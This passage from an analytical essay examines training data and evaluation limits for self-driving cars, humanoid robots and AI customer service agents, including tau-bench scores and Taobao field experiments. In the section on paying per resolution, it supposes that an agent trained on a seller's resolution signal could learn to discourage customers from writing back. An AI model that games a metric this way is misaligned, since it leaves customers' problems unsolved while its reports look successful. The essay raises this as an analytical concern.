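Language models improved fairly regularly as developers gave them more data and computing power, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. If driving has one, a company could improve its cars' driving by spending more to train larger models. In 2025 Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo tested this with 500,000 hours of recorded driving. They trained models of different sizes to predict how road users would move and to plan the car's own path. The models' errors fell according to a power law as the computing power used for training grew. Models trained with more computing power also drove better in simulation, where their mistakes affected what happened next. To make the best use of a growing computing budget, model size had to grow 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data.

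This supports the spending explanation, since companies can buy more computing power. But rare failures may not shrink at the same rate, because the errors in a scaling law are averages over all the driving in the data. At 25 miles an hour, 500,000 hours of driving is 12.5 million miles, over which human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about 47 injury crashes. A model could greatly improve its average by doing better on the uneventful miles and still do badly in the situations that lead to those crashes.

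## General-purpose robots: training data that must be made by hand

A company developing self-driving cars can collect training data from the first day by paying people to drive cars fitted with cameras. Hardly any robots cook, clean or pack boxes yet, so companies developing robots for this work have hardly any recordings to train them on. People have to make the recordings, often one movement at a time.

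### How much money robots received

Estimates of what robotics companies raised in 2025 range from about $3 billion to about $40 billion. Most of the difference comes from which robots and countries each estimate covers.

The lowest figure covers only humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, though some have wheels instead of legs and pincers instead of hands. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* puts investment in them at about $3 billion, up from $1.4 billion in 2024. Figure AI, an American start-up, raised more than $1 billion of that. State of AI, which publishes yearly predictions about the industry, had expected investment to dry up because humanoid makers had few paying customers. It now says that prediction was wrong, though it thinks its doubts about customers may still prove right.

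The larger totals cover robots of every kind. Javaheri (2026), writing for the data company PitchBook in *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends*, counts about $27.7 billion. Defence was the largest segment at $8 billion, mostly for drones, and medical robots received $1.9 billion. Neither does much to advance robots that could do general tasks such as tidying a kitchen. Robot software and AI received $3.4 billion, including $600 million for Physical Intelligence, a start-up that trains models to control many kinds of robot. Keay (2026), in *Robotics Funding Rounds by Month*, reaches about $35 billion with a list that includes biotechnology and construction. The figure of about $40 billion appears to come from the research company CB Insights.

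The investment firm F-Prime counts general-purpose robots separately from other robots. Its *State of Robotics H1 2025* (2025) projected that general-purpose robots would receive about $4.9 billion in 2025, 157% more than in 2024. F-Prime extrapolated from the first eight months and left out Chinese companies. Waymo alone raised more than $4.9 billion in 2024.

About $3 billion to $5 billion is a reasonable estimate of the venture capital that went to general-purpose robots in 2025. It excludes Tesla's and Google's own spending and spending by the Chinese state. It also counts all the money companies raised, and humanoid companies spend much of theirs on motors and factories, so investment in robot learning was probably smaller.

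Funding kept growing in 2026. Robotics start-ups of all kinds raised $9.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier, according to Crunchbase figures in Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*. PitchBook's total for the earlier quarter was $5.9 billion, more than a third higher than Crunchbase's, though both are meant to cover the whole field.

Large sums reached general-purpose robots only in 2024 and 2025, so a comparison with software may miss some results of that investment that have not appeared yet.

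### Who buys humanoid robots

Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, supplied about three-quarters of them. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and data production. About 19% went to service jobs, such as guiding visitors or fetching items in an unstaffed pharmacy, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics.

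In data production, the buyer uses the robot to record training examples for other robots. Those sales are real, but they shouldn't count as deployment because the robots are supplying training data.

The research firm Smart Analytics Global's estimate looks more encouraging. It counted about 19,100 humanoids in the same six months and put more than 70% of them in industrial and commercial uses, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). The firms may be classifying the same robots differently. A robot that a shopping centre hires to dance at an opening could be "entertainment" in one count and "commercial" in the other. Interact Analysis's figures are closer to Counterpoint's. It estimates that companies made more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that only about 10% went into real-world applications, as Wang (2026) reports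 in *Humanoid robot production surges*.

American companies sell far fewer. Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

The market is still small. Smart Analytics Global expects revenue of about $1.6 billion for 2026 on nearly 60,000 robots, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. That works out at about $27,000 per robot. Chinese customers account for more than 85% of demand. Alexei Yuzhakov (Южаков), founder of the Russian robot maker Promobot, cites a Reuters finding that Chinese state bodies spent at least $230 million in the first half of 2026 on robots, training systems and demonstration projects. If revenue rises in step with shipments, the industry took in about $500 million in that period, so state purchases may make up a large part of it. Those purchases are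 weak evidence of whether private employers find the robots worth buying.

Few humanoid robots work in factories because most can't yet do the work well enough, not because they are too expensive. The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by 72% in two years, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000), according to a December 2026 report by *The Economist* that the Hindustan Times republished. A factory would recover that cost quickly if the robot could replace a worker's shift.

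### A year in one factory

ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings for cars, has used about a dozen humanoids from Leju Robotics for a year. They lift metal parts and load them into machines. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* gives unusually specific figures for this, without sources:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Above 98% |
| Time for one loading cycle | 35 to 40 seconds, against about 15 for a skilled worker |
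| Practice before the grip was steady | About 15,000 grasps |
| Parts handled in the first year | More than 60,000 |
| Running time in the first year | About 1,000 hours |

The robots took a year to handle 60,000 parts, which a skilled worker at 15 seconds a part would handle in 250 hours, or between six and seven working weeks. The 1,000 hours of running time looks like a total for the whole group, since it works out to one part a minute, and a dozen robots that each ran that long would have handled far more. If so, each robot ran for less than two hours a week, which makes this a pilot project whatever the success rate.

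A robot that succeeds 98% of the time also needs regular human help. At 35 to 40 seconds a cycle, it fails about every half hour, and somebody has to notice and pick up the part.

Humanoid robots can be useful in small factories, which change their production lines often. A fixed robotic arm can finish a cycle in 10 seconds, but it doesn't adapt when the tools change. ZhaoFeng's humanoids handle more than ten types of part at 15 workstations. Humanoids are at least eight years from doing jobs such as wiring, welding and painting, according to City News Service.

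The 15,000 practice grasps would have taken one robot about 156 hours, or twelve robots 13 hours, if each took as long as a full loading cycle. That is not much time, but it adds up if a company has to repeat the practice for every new part, bench and lighting arrangement. City News Service reports that success rates above 95% are feasible in a laboratory, but that oil on the floor, people walking past and changing light made further training necessary on the production line.

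### What robots could do elsewhere in 2026

Early in 2026, Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* reviewed the evidence on whether robots of any shape could do individual tasks without a person controlling them. Robots that mostly move around, such as delivery robots, already work commercially in several cities. Robots that handle objects work mainly in warehouses, where the company controls the surroundings and the task is to pick things up and put them elsewhere. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows anything from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed. Roboticists told Epoch AI that such warehouse systems succeed more than 99% of the time.

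Performance drops quickly as tasks get harder. Figure AI's humanoid sorted packages for an hour on uncut video with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of a worker's speed. Physical Intelligence set its robots a series of difficult household and precision tasks, such as unlocking a door with a key, and they succeeded about 52% of the time on average. No robot had assembled a piece of IKEA furniture, and in the closest attempt, a person did all the screwing.

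Epoch AI regards the main problem as transfer, which is a robot's ability to do a task it learned in one place with other objects or in another building. Most demonstrations don't test this, but Physical Intelligence's models folded laundry and tidied in homes that were not in their training data. In the task that used a key, the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned those particular locks.

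Speed matters less than it seems, because a robot that folds shirts at a fifth of human speed is still useful if it works while everybody is out. ZhaoFeng's robots, however, have to keep up with a production line.

### Four ways to record an action

Most of the leading robot systems are now vision-language-action models. Developers start with a model that has already learned from text and images, then train it to produce movements. Each training example contains what the robot's cameras saw, an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and the movement that followed. The model learns to imitate these examples. Language models also start by imitating examples, but people had already written that text for other reasons. Web pages that mention picking up a cup don't list the motor commands for doing it.

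The most direct way to get those commands is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task while a computer records the camera footage and the position of every motor. The recordings fit the robot exactly but are slow to make, because one person and one robot produce at most one hour of data per hour. Yuzhakov describes a training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, where people taught about a hundred humanoids to sort boxes, pack noodles and make coffee. The robots worked at about 20% of human speed, and an inexperienced trainer sometimes needed 300 attempts to get one usable fragment of movement. AgiBot runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in Shanghai that contains a mock convenience store.

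A cheaper method collects data without a robot. People do ordinary tasks with a hand-held gripper instead of their fingers. The gripper has a camera and records its own path, which a robot with a similar gripper can follow. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes how Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, used such devices to collect more than 100,000 hours of data in homes, shops, offices and factories. Xiaomi's researchers criticise teleoperation for producing many near-copies of the same few tasks. Their model still needed a second stage of training on about 10,000 hours of data, most of it from real robots, to learn to move a robot's arms and to follow instructions phrased the way people give them.

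Other developers film people at work. Asimov, a start-up in San Francisco, pays people to wear sensors at work and sometimes offers to pay their whole salary. It also runs a cleaning company that offers new customers a free three-hour clean by a cleaner wearing sensors. Later cleans start at $10 an hour. *The Economist* infers from the price difference that a home Asimov has already recorded is worth less to the company than a new one. Video of people is plentiful, but human hands have more joints than most robot grippers, and flat video doesn't show exactly how far away things are.

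Simulation is the cheapest source and works well for teaching robots to walk and run. It works badly for handling objects because contact is hard to simulate, as Goldberg (2025) explains in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*. Whether a glass slips depends on friction, which changes with microscopic features of its surface, and on tiny deformations in the gripper. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop it. Researchers who trained the model *Being-H0.5* (2026) limited simulated data to 26% of their training material because too much of it improves scores on standard tests while widening the gap between the simulator and real robots.

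The datasets have grown quickly:

| Dataset | Hours | How people made it |
|---|---|---|
| DROID (2024) | 500 | Teleoperated arms in 86 places |
| Three parts of Open X-Embodiment (2024) | About 600 | Robot arms at several research institutions |
| Robot data for *Being-H0.5* (2026) | About 14,000 | Pooled from many collections and 30 types of robot |
| Open-HumanWAM-50K (2026) | 50,000 | First-person video of people, with hand movements marked |
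| Xiaomi (2026) | More than 100,000 | Hand-held grippers |

The figures for DROID and Open X-Embodiment come from *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026). DROID's 500 hours consist of about 95,000 recordings averaging 19 seconds each. The largest collections were recorded without robots, which is how they became so large. An hour of hand-held gripper data is presumably less useful for training a robot than an hour of its own movements, though nobody has established how much less.

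Developers don't publish what an hour of robot data costs them. If an operator, a robot and the checking together cost $50 per usable hour, repeating DROID would cost $25,000 and collecting 100,000 hours would cost $5 million, both tiny amounts compared with what investors have provided. City News Service reports that a general-purpose model typically needs tens of millions of hours, while only about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide. At the same rate, ten million hours would cost $500 million. That is expensive but not out of reach, so under the earlier sorting of constraints, robot data is an input for sale at a rising price.

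### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the shortage is far larger. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and look at the text and images used to train large models that handle both. The largest robot dataset that anyone had reported when he wrote, in August 2025, held about one year of recordings. At that rate, he says, collecting as much training data for a robot as ChatGPT had would take 100,000 years.

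Text is simple to convert into reading time. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need 40 billion minutes, or about 76,000 years, to read a hypothetical collection of 10 trillion words. Images add to the total in the same way, once a viewing time is chosen for each one.

Goldberg's figure is a comparison, not a forecast, and it depends on three assumptions that newer evidence casts some doubt on. One is that collection stays at its current speed. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of hand-held data amount to 11.4 years, more than ten times the largest dataset Goldberg knew of. *The Economist* quotes an estimate by the head of a Californian robotics company that 10,000 robots could gather data faster than YouTube gains video. If 10,000 robots recorded day and night, they would collect 10,000 years of data each year and close the gap in ten years.

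Goldberg also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. But robot models are built on models that can already recognize a cup and interpret "on the shelf". They still have to learn movement, and how much data that takes is unknown. Finally, an hour of recorded movement may teach a model much more or much less than an hour of reading, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

He accepts that general-purpose robots will come eventually, but proposes putting robots to work sooner on narrow jobs, using conventional engineering wherever learning isn't reliable enough, and collecting training data as they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has collected 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. Farboodi and colleagues modelled this loop, in which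 ordinary business yields training data. Here the data lacks variety, because the machines handle many shapes of box but no shirts or dirty pans.

### What more data buys

Several groups have measured how robot models improve as their data grows. In the Xiaomi study, researchers trained the same model on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of gripper recordings and checked how far its predicted movements were from a person's in recordings it had not been trained on. Errors fell with each increase in data. With the two smaller amounts, the model began to memorise its examples, and its predictions got worse again as training continued. They also trained models with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion weights on all 20,000 hours. Larger models did better, but model size made less difference than the amount of data. The researchers concluded that data was the main bottleneck, which matches the definition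 of a binding constraint used earlier.

Models that made better predictions after the first stage of training also succeeded more often on real robots after the second stage, in rooms they had never seen. In Xiaomi's own tests on four difficult tasks, with less than ten hours of extra data per task on average, its model succeeded 75% of the time, against 40% for π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence.

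*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) covers a wider range, from 100 to 50,000 hours of first-person video. Its researchers found that success on robot tasks rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the hours:

S = a + b × log₁₀(hours)

Here S is the success rate, and a and b are constants that depend on the task. Every tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points, b. Going from 100 to 50,000 hours is a 500-fold increase, and repeating that gain would take a total of 25 million hours. The law must eventually stop holding, because success can't exceed 100%. Over the measured range, more data always helped, but each additional hour helped less.

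The success of the final models in that project also depended heavily on the test. One succeeded in 92% of simulated trials when the scenes were tidy and 69% when the researchers randomised them. A version trained on both human and robot data reached 93% and 85%, so adding robot data hardly changed the score on tidy scenes but removed much of the drop on randomised ones. *Mind to Hand* (2025) found something similar on a smaller scale. A model's errors followed a predictable curve as training continued, but when its training pictures lacked variation in lighting and viewpoint, it did badly once those changed.

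It is less clear whether more data also makes robots more precise. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) notes that most scaling studies have pursued breadth, meaning more objects, rooms and tasks. It treats precision as a largely separate problem, so a robot could recognise any plug in any kitchen and still miss the socket by two millimetres. If that is right, 100,000 hours of varied household recordings could make robots much better at tidying but not much better at wiring a car.

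### What it costs to see an improvement

A developer also needs trials to find out whether a new version of a robot is better than the old one. Suppose the old version succeeds with probability p₁ and the new one with probability p₂. The number of trials that each version needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5% in a two-sided test, so the test would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty if the versions were equally good. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, as in Kalra and Paddock's formula for cars. For rates of 90% and 95%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025, or about 430 trials.

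| Success rates to tell apart | Trials per version | Robot time at two minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 75% | About 27 | About an hour |
| 90% and 95% | About 430 | 14 hours |
| 99% and 99.5% | About 4,700 | 156 hours |
| 99.9% and 99.95% | About 47,000 | 65 days |

Both versions need that many trials, so the totals are twice as large. As with cars, each extra nine of reliability takes about ten times as many trials to test. A laboratory can therefore see its progress on a weak robot in an afternoon, but a good robot takes weeks, during which the laboratory can't tell which of its ideas worked. Software developers avoid this wait by running their trials in parallel.

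These are also the easy cases, because the formula treats all trials as alike. Showing that a robot works in homes takes trials in many homes, since 430 trials in one kitchen mostly measure how well it works in that kitchen.

In a study that Epoch AI cites, the Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with single-task specialist models, using 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The real trials would be enough for about two comparisons between a 90% and a 95% success rate. Simulation is a reasonable way to rank models if the simulator's errors affect them all equally, which is hardest to guarantee for tasks that depend on physical contact.

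A company with robots already at work can detect small improvements much more easily. ZhaoFeng's 60,000 loadings, split between two versions of the software, would be enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 98% to about 98.3%. The factory gets these trials from its normal production, and it is immediately clear on the line whether a part is in place. But these trials measure only how well a robot loads wheel bearings.

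Robots also have to be tested for wear, and those tests can't be shortened much. The wires in a robot's joints break after enough bending. Reflex, a Brooklyn company that builds wheeled humanoids, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. Testing that at one bend a second would take more than seven months.

### The missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks investors are paying for the wrong data. In September 2025 he wrote that "today's humanoid robots will not learn how to be dexterous", however much venture capitalists and technology companies spend on training them, according to *Silicon Valley summit offers rare insight into humanoid robots* (O'Brien, 2025).

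Brooks argues that the recordings leave out touch. A person doing up a button or taking an egg from a box feels pressure and the first hint of slipping, and corrects their grip before anything is visible. Video shows the fingers moving but not what they feel. Developers could train language and image models on huge existing collections of text and photographs, but no such collection exists for touch. If Brooks is right, buying another million hours of video would only add to something that is not scarce, as with the 30,000 hospital cupboards that nobody could grade in the earlier example.

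Others who work on robot hands agree that they lag behind human hands, though they don't always draw the same conclusion. Ludovic Righetti of New York University told *The Economist* that robotic hands can be extremely dexterous but are less sensitive than human ones. People can find a single grain of sand by touch. Cosima du Pasquier, who co-founded a company to give robots a sense of touch, said humanoids have "a very, very big hill to climb".

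Two results are evidence against the strong form of Brooks's claim. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key in a lock, which the person who set the challenge considered extremely hard without force sensing. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, says its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Cables that twist and sag are among the hardest things for robots to handle, so this is a serious counterexample if the company's figure is accurate. Neither case refutes Brooks outright, because the average success rate for the set of tasks that included the key was about 52%, and CATL's robots do one job in one place.

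A second reply is that many jobs don't need a sensitive hand. ZhaoFeng's robots pick up steel rings 80 to 120 millimetres across, and pincers may be good enough for work like that.

Researchers can also record touch. The RH20T dataset already includes force measurements and sound from four types of robot arm. City News Service reports that investors have become less keen on complete humanoids this year and are moving money towards dexterous hands, touch sensors and robot models. If that continues, it will directly test Brooks's objection, since money can end a shortage caused by never having recorded the data. The shortage would last longer if nobody can build a sensor that is both sensitive and tough enough for factory use, or if touch recordings from one hand turn out to be useless for another.

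Brooks also has a safety objection that more data would not resolve. In Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, he says he would not go within three feet of a humanoid, because the strength it needs to be useful also makes it dangerous when it loses its balance. Safety rules generally keep people away from industrial robots, and a humanoid that had to work behind a fence couldn't do jobs that involve helping someone.

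### When a general language model controls the robot

*The Economist* reported in December that Astra, OpenAI's latest large language model, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm and given video from the robot's point of view. OpenAI did not design Astra to control machines.

The magazine gives no success rate, so this is only a demonstration. Painting is also a forgiving task, because the brush can move slowly, a stroke two millimetres off does no harm, and the camera shows the result after each stroke, so the model can correct its work. Picking up a wet glass has none of these advantages. Even so, the result is relevant to Goldberg's estimate, because it suggests that a robot can get some of its skill from a model whose training had nothing to do with robots.

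Robot makers already use language models in less striking ways. Figure AI has connected its humanoids to OpenAI's models so that the robots can work out what a person wants done. Xiaomi's researchers used a general model to write descriptions of all 100,000 hours of their recordings in about two weeks, a job they considered impractical for people. In both cases, spending on chatbots improved robots, but robot funding totals don't include it.

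Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, argues that once a robot can reliably carry out single acts of dexterity, the intelligence to chain them into complex tasks will already be there. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. His company would benefit if people believed him. Even if he is right about the planning, the hardest part, getting robots to perform the single acts reliably, would remain unsolved.

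## Customer service: deciding whether a problem was solved

A large customer service department produces training data every day because it stores its workers' chats with customers, whereas robot companies have to make most of theirs by hand. Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, had about 38,000 customer service workers in 2024 and handled up to a million chats a day during big sales, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

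Attempts are cheap too. In the *τ-bench* tests (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), one practice conversation cost about 61 cents, of which 38 cents paid for GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, to answer the customer and 23 cents paid for a second language model to play the customer. At that price 10,000 conversations cost about $6,100, and a developer can run many at once.

Recordings and attempts are plentiful, but companies often lack a reliable way to tell whether a conversation solved the customer's problem. A chat ends when the customer stops typing, and people stop both when they are satisfied and when they give up.

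### Resolution, containment and satisfaction

Companies mostly judge customer service by three measures:

- Resolution means that the customer's problem was really solved.
- Containment means that the customer never reached a person.
- Satisfaction is how the customer rates the service.

An invented ticket shows how they can disagree. Marta has sent back a kettle and is waiting for a $60 refund, so she writes to the shop's AI agent. The conversation could end in at least four ways:

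| What happens | Contained? | Marta's rating (out of 5) | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent promises a refund but never issues it | Yes | 5 | No |
| The agent issues the refund after asking for the order number four times | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| The agent can't find the parcel and passes Marta to an employee, who issues the refund | No | 4 | Yes |
| Marta gets stuck, closes the chat and gives up | Yes | None | No |

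Three of the four conversations are contained, but only one of those three solves the problem, and the highest rating goes to a conversation that achieves nothing.

Resolution matters most to the customer and is the hardest of the three to observe, because it depends on what happens after the chat. Companies often check instead whether the customer comes back with the same problem. On Taobao, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, although human agents handled nearly all of the chats. Some of these customers probably only wanted an update on their refund. This measure also misses customers who give up, as Marta does in the last row. Ratings have a more obvious gap, since customers rated only 17% of the chats.

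There are enough chats to measure even small changes in these numbers. By the formula used earlier for robots, a company would need about 38,000 chats per version of its software to detect a fall in repeat contacts from 43% to 42%. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Taobao receives about 400,000 requests a day for chats about existing orders, so it would have enough for both versions within five hours. It would then wait a week to see who came back. The result would measure repeat contacts precisely, but it still wouldn't show how many problems were solved.

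### Paying per resolution

Some sellers of customer service software charge for each problem resolved instead of a monthly fee, so the buyer pays nothing for failed conversations. The seller defines success, however, which makes this pricing a weaker check on whether problems were solved than it seems. Sellers advertise a resolution rate, the share of customers' problems they count as solved without a human worker, and the definition varies by seller.

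Suppose a seller counts a chat as resolved if the customer doesn't ask for a person and doesn't write again within three days. The shop would then pay for every version of Marta's conversation except the one in which an employee helped her.

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 chats, and the seller counts 600 as resolved and charges $1 for each. If 150 of those 600 customers still have their problem, the shop has paid $600 for 450 solutions, or $1.33 each. If 100 of the 150 phone the shop, and each call costs $6 to answer, the total is $1,200, or $2.67 for each problem the agent solved. The invoice still shows a price of $1 and a resolution rate of 60%.

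This arrangement also rewards the seller for making it hard for customers to reach a person. If the developer trains the agent on the same signal, the agent may learn to discourage customers from writing back, much as the hypothetical hospital robot would learn to make cupboards look full.

The shop could pay for a better check by contacting 1,000 randomly chosen customers a week later and looking at their accounts. This would give the true resolution rate to within about three percentage points. At $5 per check, it would cost $5,000. A developer who wanted 100,000 checked conversations for training would pay $500,000, which is a lot for one shop but little for a large AI company. In the earlier classification, this verifier is expensive rather than missing, at least for problems like refunds, where an account shows what happened.

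In January, the research firm Gartner (2026) predicted that the cost per resolution for AI customer service would rise above $3 by 2030, more than many consumer companies pay for workers in cheaper countries. It expects data centres to cost more, sellers to stop subsidising their prices, and companies to use AI for harder cases that take more computing. The forecast depends on how quickly the computing needed for each case becomes cheaper.

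### How τ-bench tests an agent

The best-known test of AI customer service is τ-bench ("tau-bench"). Yao and colleagues built it at Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service. The test works as follows:

1. The researchers create a small imaginary company with a database, a set of software tools and a written policy. The retail version has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. One of its rules is that customers can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once.
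2. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts.
3. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records and uses its tools to change the database. It has at most 30 actions, counting both replies and uses of a tool.
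4. When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the final database with the one correct outcome, which the researchers worked out beforehand. It also checks that the agent's messages contain the required facts, in this case the amounts 54.04 and 41.64.

The agent passes only if the database and the facts are both right. The check is quick and objective because the researchers rewrote each customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible. They had prepared an answer key, as Wei recommends, but real customers' requests don't come with one. Even with an answer key, the check can miss policy violations, such as processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

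Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of reliability. Programmers often ask whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, which they call pass@k, because they can run tests and keep the program that works. A customer service agent has only one chance with each customer. The researchers therefore defined pass^k as the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c out of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

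pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With three successes in four runs and k = 2, this is 3/6, or 50%. For the same runs pass@2 is 100%, since any two of them include at least one success.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9 to the power of eight, or 43%. An agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth has the same 90% average, but its pass^8 is 90%. A company would much rather have the second agent, because the company could learn which requests to send to a person.

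In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail, the rate at which it solved a task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard, this rate would have been about 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

The researchers also removed the written policy from GPT-4o's instructions. Its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so it had mostly been relying on common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules about baggage and refunds are less intuitive, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

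### Scores since 2024

Models have become much better at these tests. This table gives the best published success rates for a single attempt:

| Test | Earlier best | Later best |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | 61.2% (2024) | 88.9% (October 2026) |
| τ-bench, airline | 35.2% (2024) | 87.3% (October 2026) |
| τ-Knowledge, banking | 25.5% (March 2026) | 37.4% (May 2026) |

The October figures come from *J-tau* (2026), in which Yano, Hirako and colleagues made a Japanese version of τ-bench and reran the English one for comparison. They did not test OpenAI's Astra, so the best current models may do better.

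Part of the rise in scores since 2024 comes from repairs to the test. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline version lists known faults in 24 of its 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. If no model could pass a faulty task, the highest possible score would have been 52%, so GPT-4o's 35.2% was probably better than it looked.

Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid in the revised version. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.1% of the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair, but only 27.8% of the six they repaired. Faults in the test may therefore explain most of the gap between the best models and a perfect airline score. This isn't true of retail, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.5% of the tasks that needed no repair.

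They also found a scoring error. When a model kept returning empty replies, the software dropped the conversation from the count instead of recording a failure. One small model ended half of its airline conversations this way and scored 93.3%. It scored 28.7% when those conversations were counted as failures. The table above uses the corrected method, which changes the scores of strong models very little.

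The simulated customers make mistakes too. In the Japanese retail tasks, one of the strongest models failed 63 of 342 conversations. An AI judge blamed the simulated customer for 36 of these failures and the agent for 23. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people in such tests. The tests could overstate or understate how well an agent would do with real customers, who may be more confused than simulated ones or may explain their problems better.

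Newer versions of the test are harder. τ²-bench, from June 2025, added a phone company whose customers have to change settings on their own phones while the agent guides them. Models did 18 to 25 percentage points worse when they had to guide someone than when they acted alone, according to *DuplexWorld* (2026). By October 2026 the best score on the phone company's tasks was 98.5%.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) introduced an imaginary bank with 698 internal documents. The agent has to find the relevant rules itself, and it can learn about some of its tools only from the documents. For example, a customer who has lost a wallet may ask the agent to freeze a card when the bank's rules require it to cancel the card. A task takes 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool uses on average, so the agent has many chances to make a mistake that spoils the result.

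The best model solved 25.5% of the banking tasks, and no model solved more than 13.4% of them in all four attempts. When the researchers gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best score was still only 39.7%, so the models had trouble applying the rules correctly as well as finding them. By May, the best score without this help had risen to 37.4%, according to Barres, one of the researchers.

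Phone calls are harder for AI agents than written chats. On *τ-Voice*, which uses the same kind of task, GPT-5 solved 85% of tasks in writing, while voice agents solved 31% to 51% with clear audio. In August 2026, *DuplexWorld* tested voice agents in six simulated settings, and none succeeded more than 67.4% of the time in any setting. Barres reports that voice agents had closed most of the gap to simpler text models in about eight months, so these figures may soon be out of date.

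### CRMArena-Pro

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, has its own test, *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025). It gives AI agents 19 kinds of sales and customer service task in a working copy of the company's software filled with invented records. Leading models succeeded about 58% of the time when the request contained everything they needed, and 35% of the time when they had to get the details from a simulated customer over several messages. The gap suggests that finding out what a customer wants is difficult in itself, apart from carrying out the request.

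The results also varied by type of work. The best models successfully followed a fixed procedure more than 83% of the time. But almost none refused to reveal confidential information, such as another customer's details, unless the researchers instructed them to refuse, and those instructions often made them worse at their tasks. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones would probably do much better, judging by the gains on τ-bench.

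### Field experiments

Several large studies have tested AI with real customers. The best known, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, covered 5,179 support workers. Their company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare workers with and without it. Workers with the assistant resolved about 14% more problems per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that newer and less skilled workers gained most and the most experienced gained little. Ni and colleagues add that service quality did not change on average. The study shows that AI can help support workers, but not that it can replace them, and the 14% figure depends on what the company counted as resolved.

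Alibaba ran two randomised experiments on Taobao in 2024. In the first months of the year it gave some new workers an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The worker could send, edit or ignore the suggestion. In August it tried an AI agent that talked to customers itself while a worker supervised. The agent handled only standardised requests, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the study.

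| Effect on | AI drafts for a worker (Ni and colleagues) | AI agent answers the customer (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | 1.1% shorter | 16.8% shorter |
| Customer rating (out of 5) | 0.04 higher | 0.41 lower |
| Repeat contacts about the same problem | No clear change | No clear change |

The figures for the AI agent cover only the standardised requests. Alibaba would have judged the AI agent more successful than the assistant on speed alone, but would have preferred the assistant on customer ratings. Neither made a difference to repeat contacts.

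Results for some workers differed greatly from the averages. Among the best fifth of workers, the assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues think it disrupted how these workers divided their attention between several chats at once.

The AI agent finished 35% of its 11,069 chats without help. If these are typical, it completed about 2% of all Taobao's chats on its own. In the rest a worker took over, and the timing mattered a great deal:

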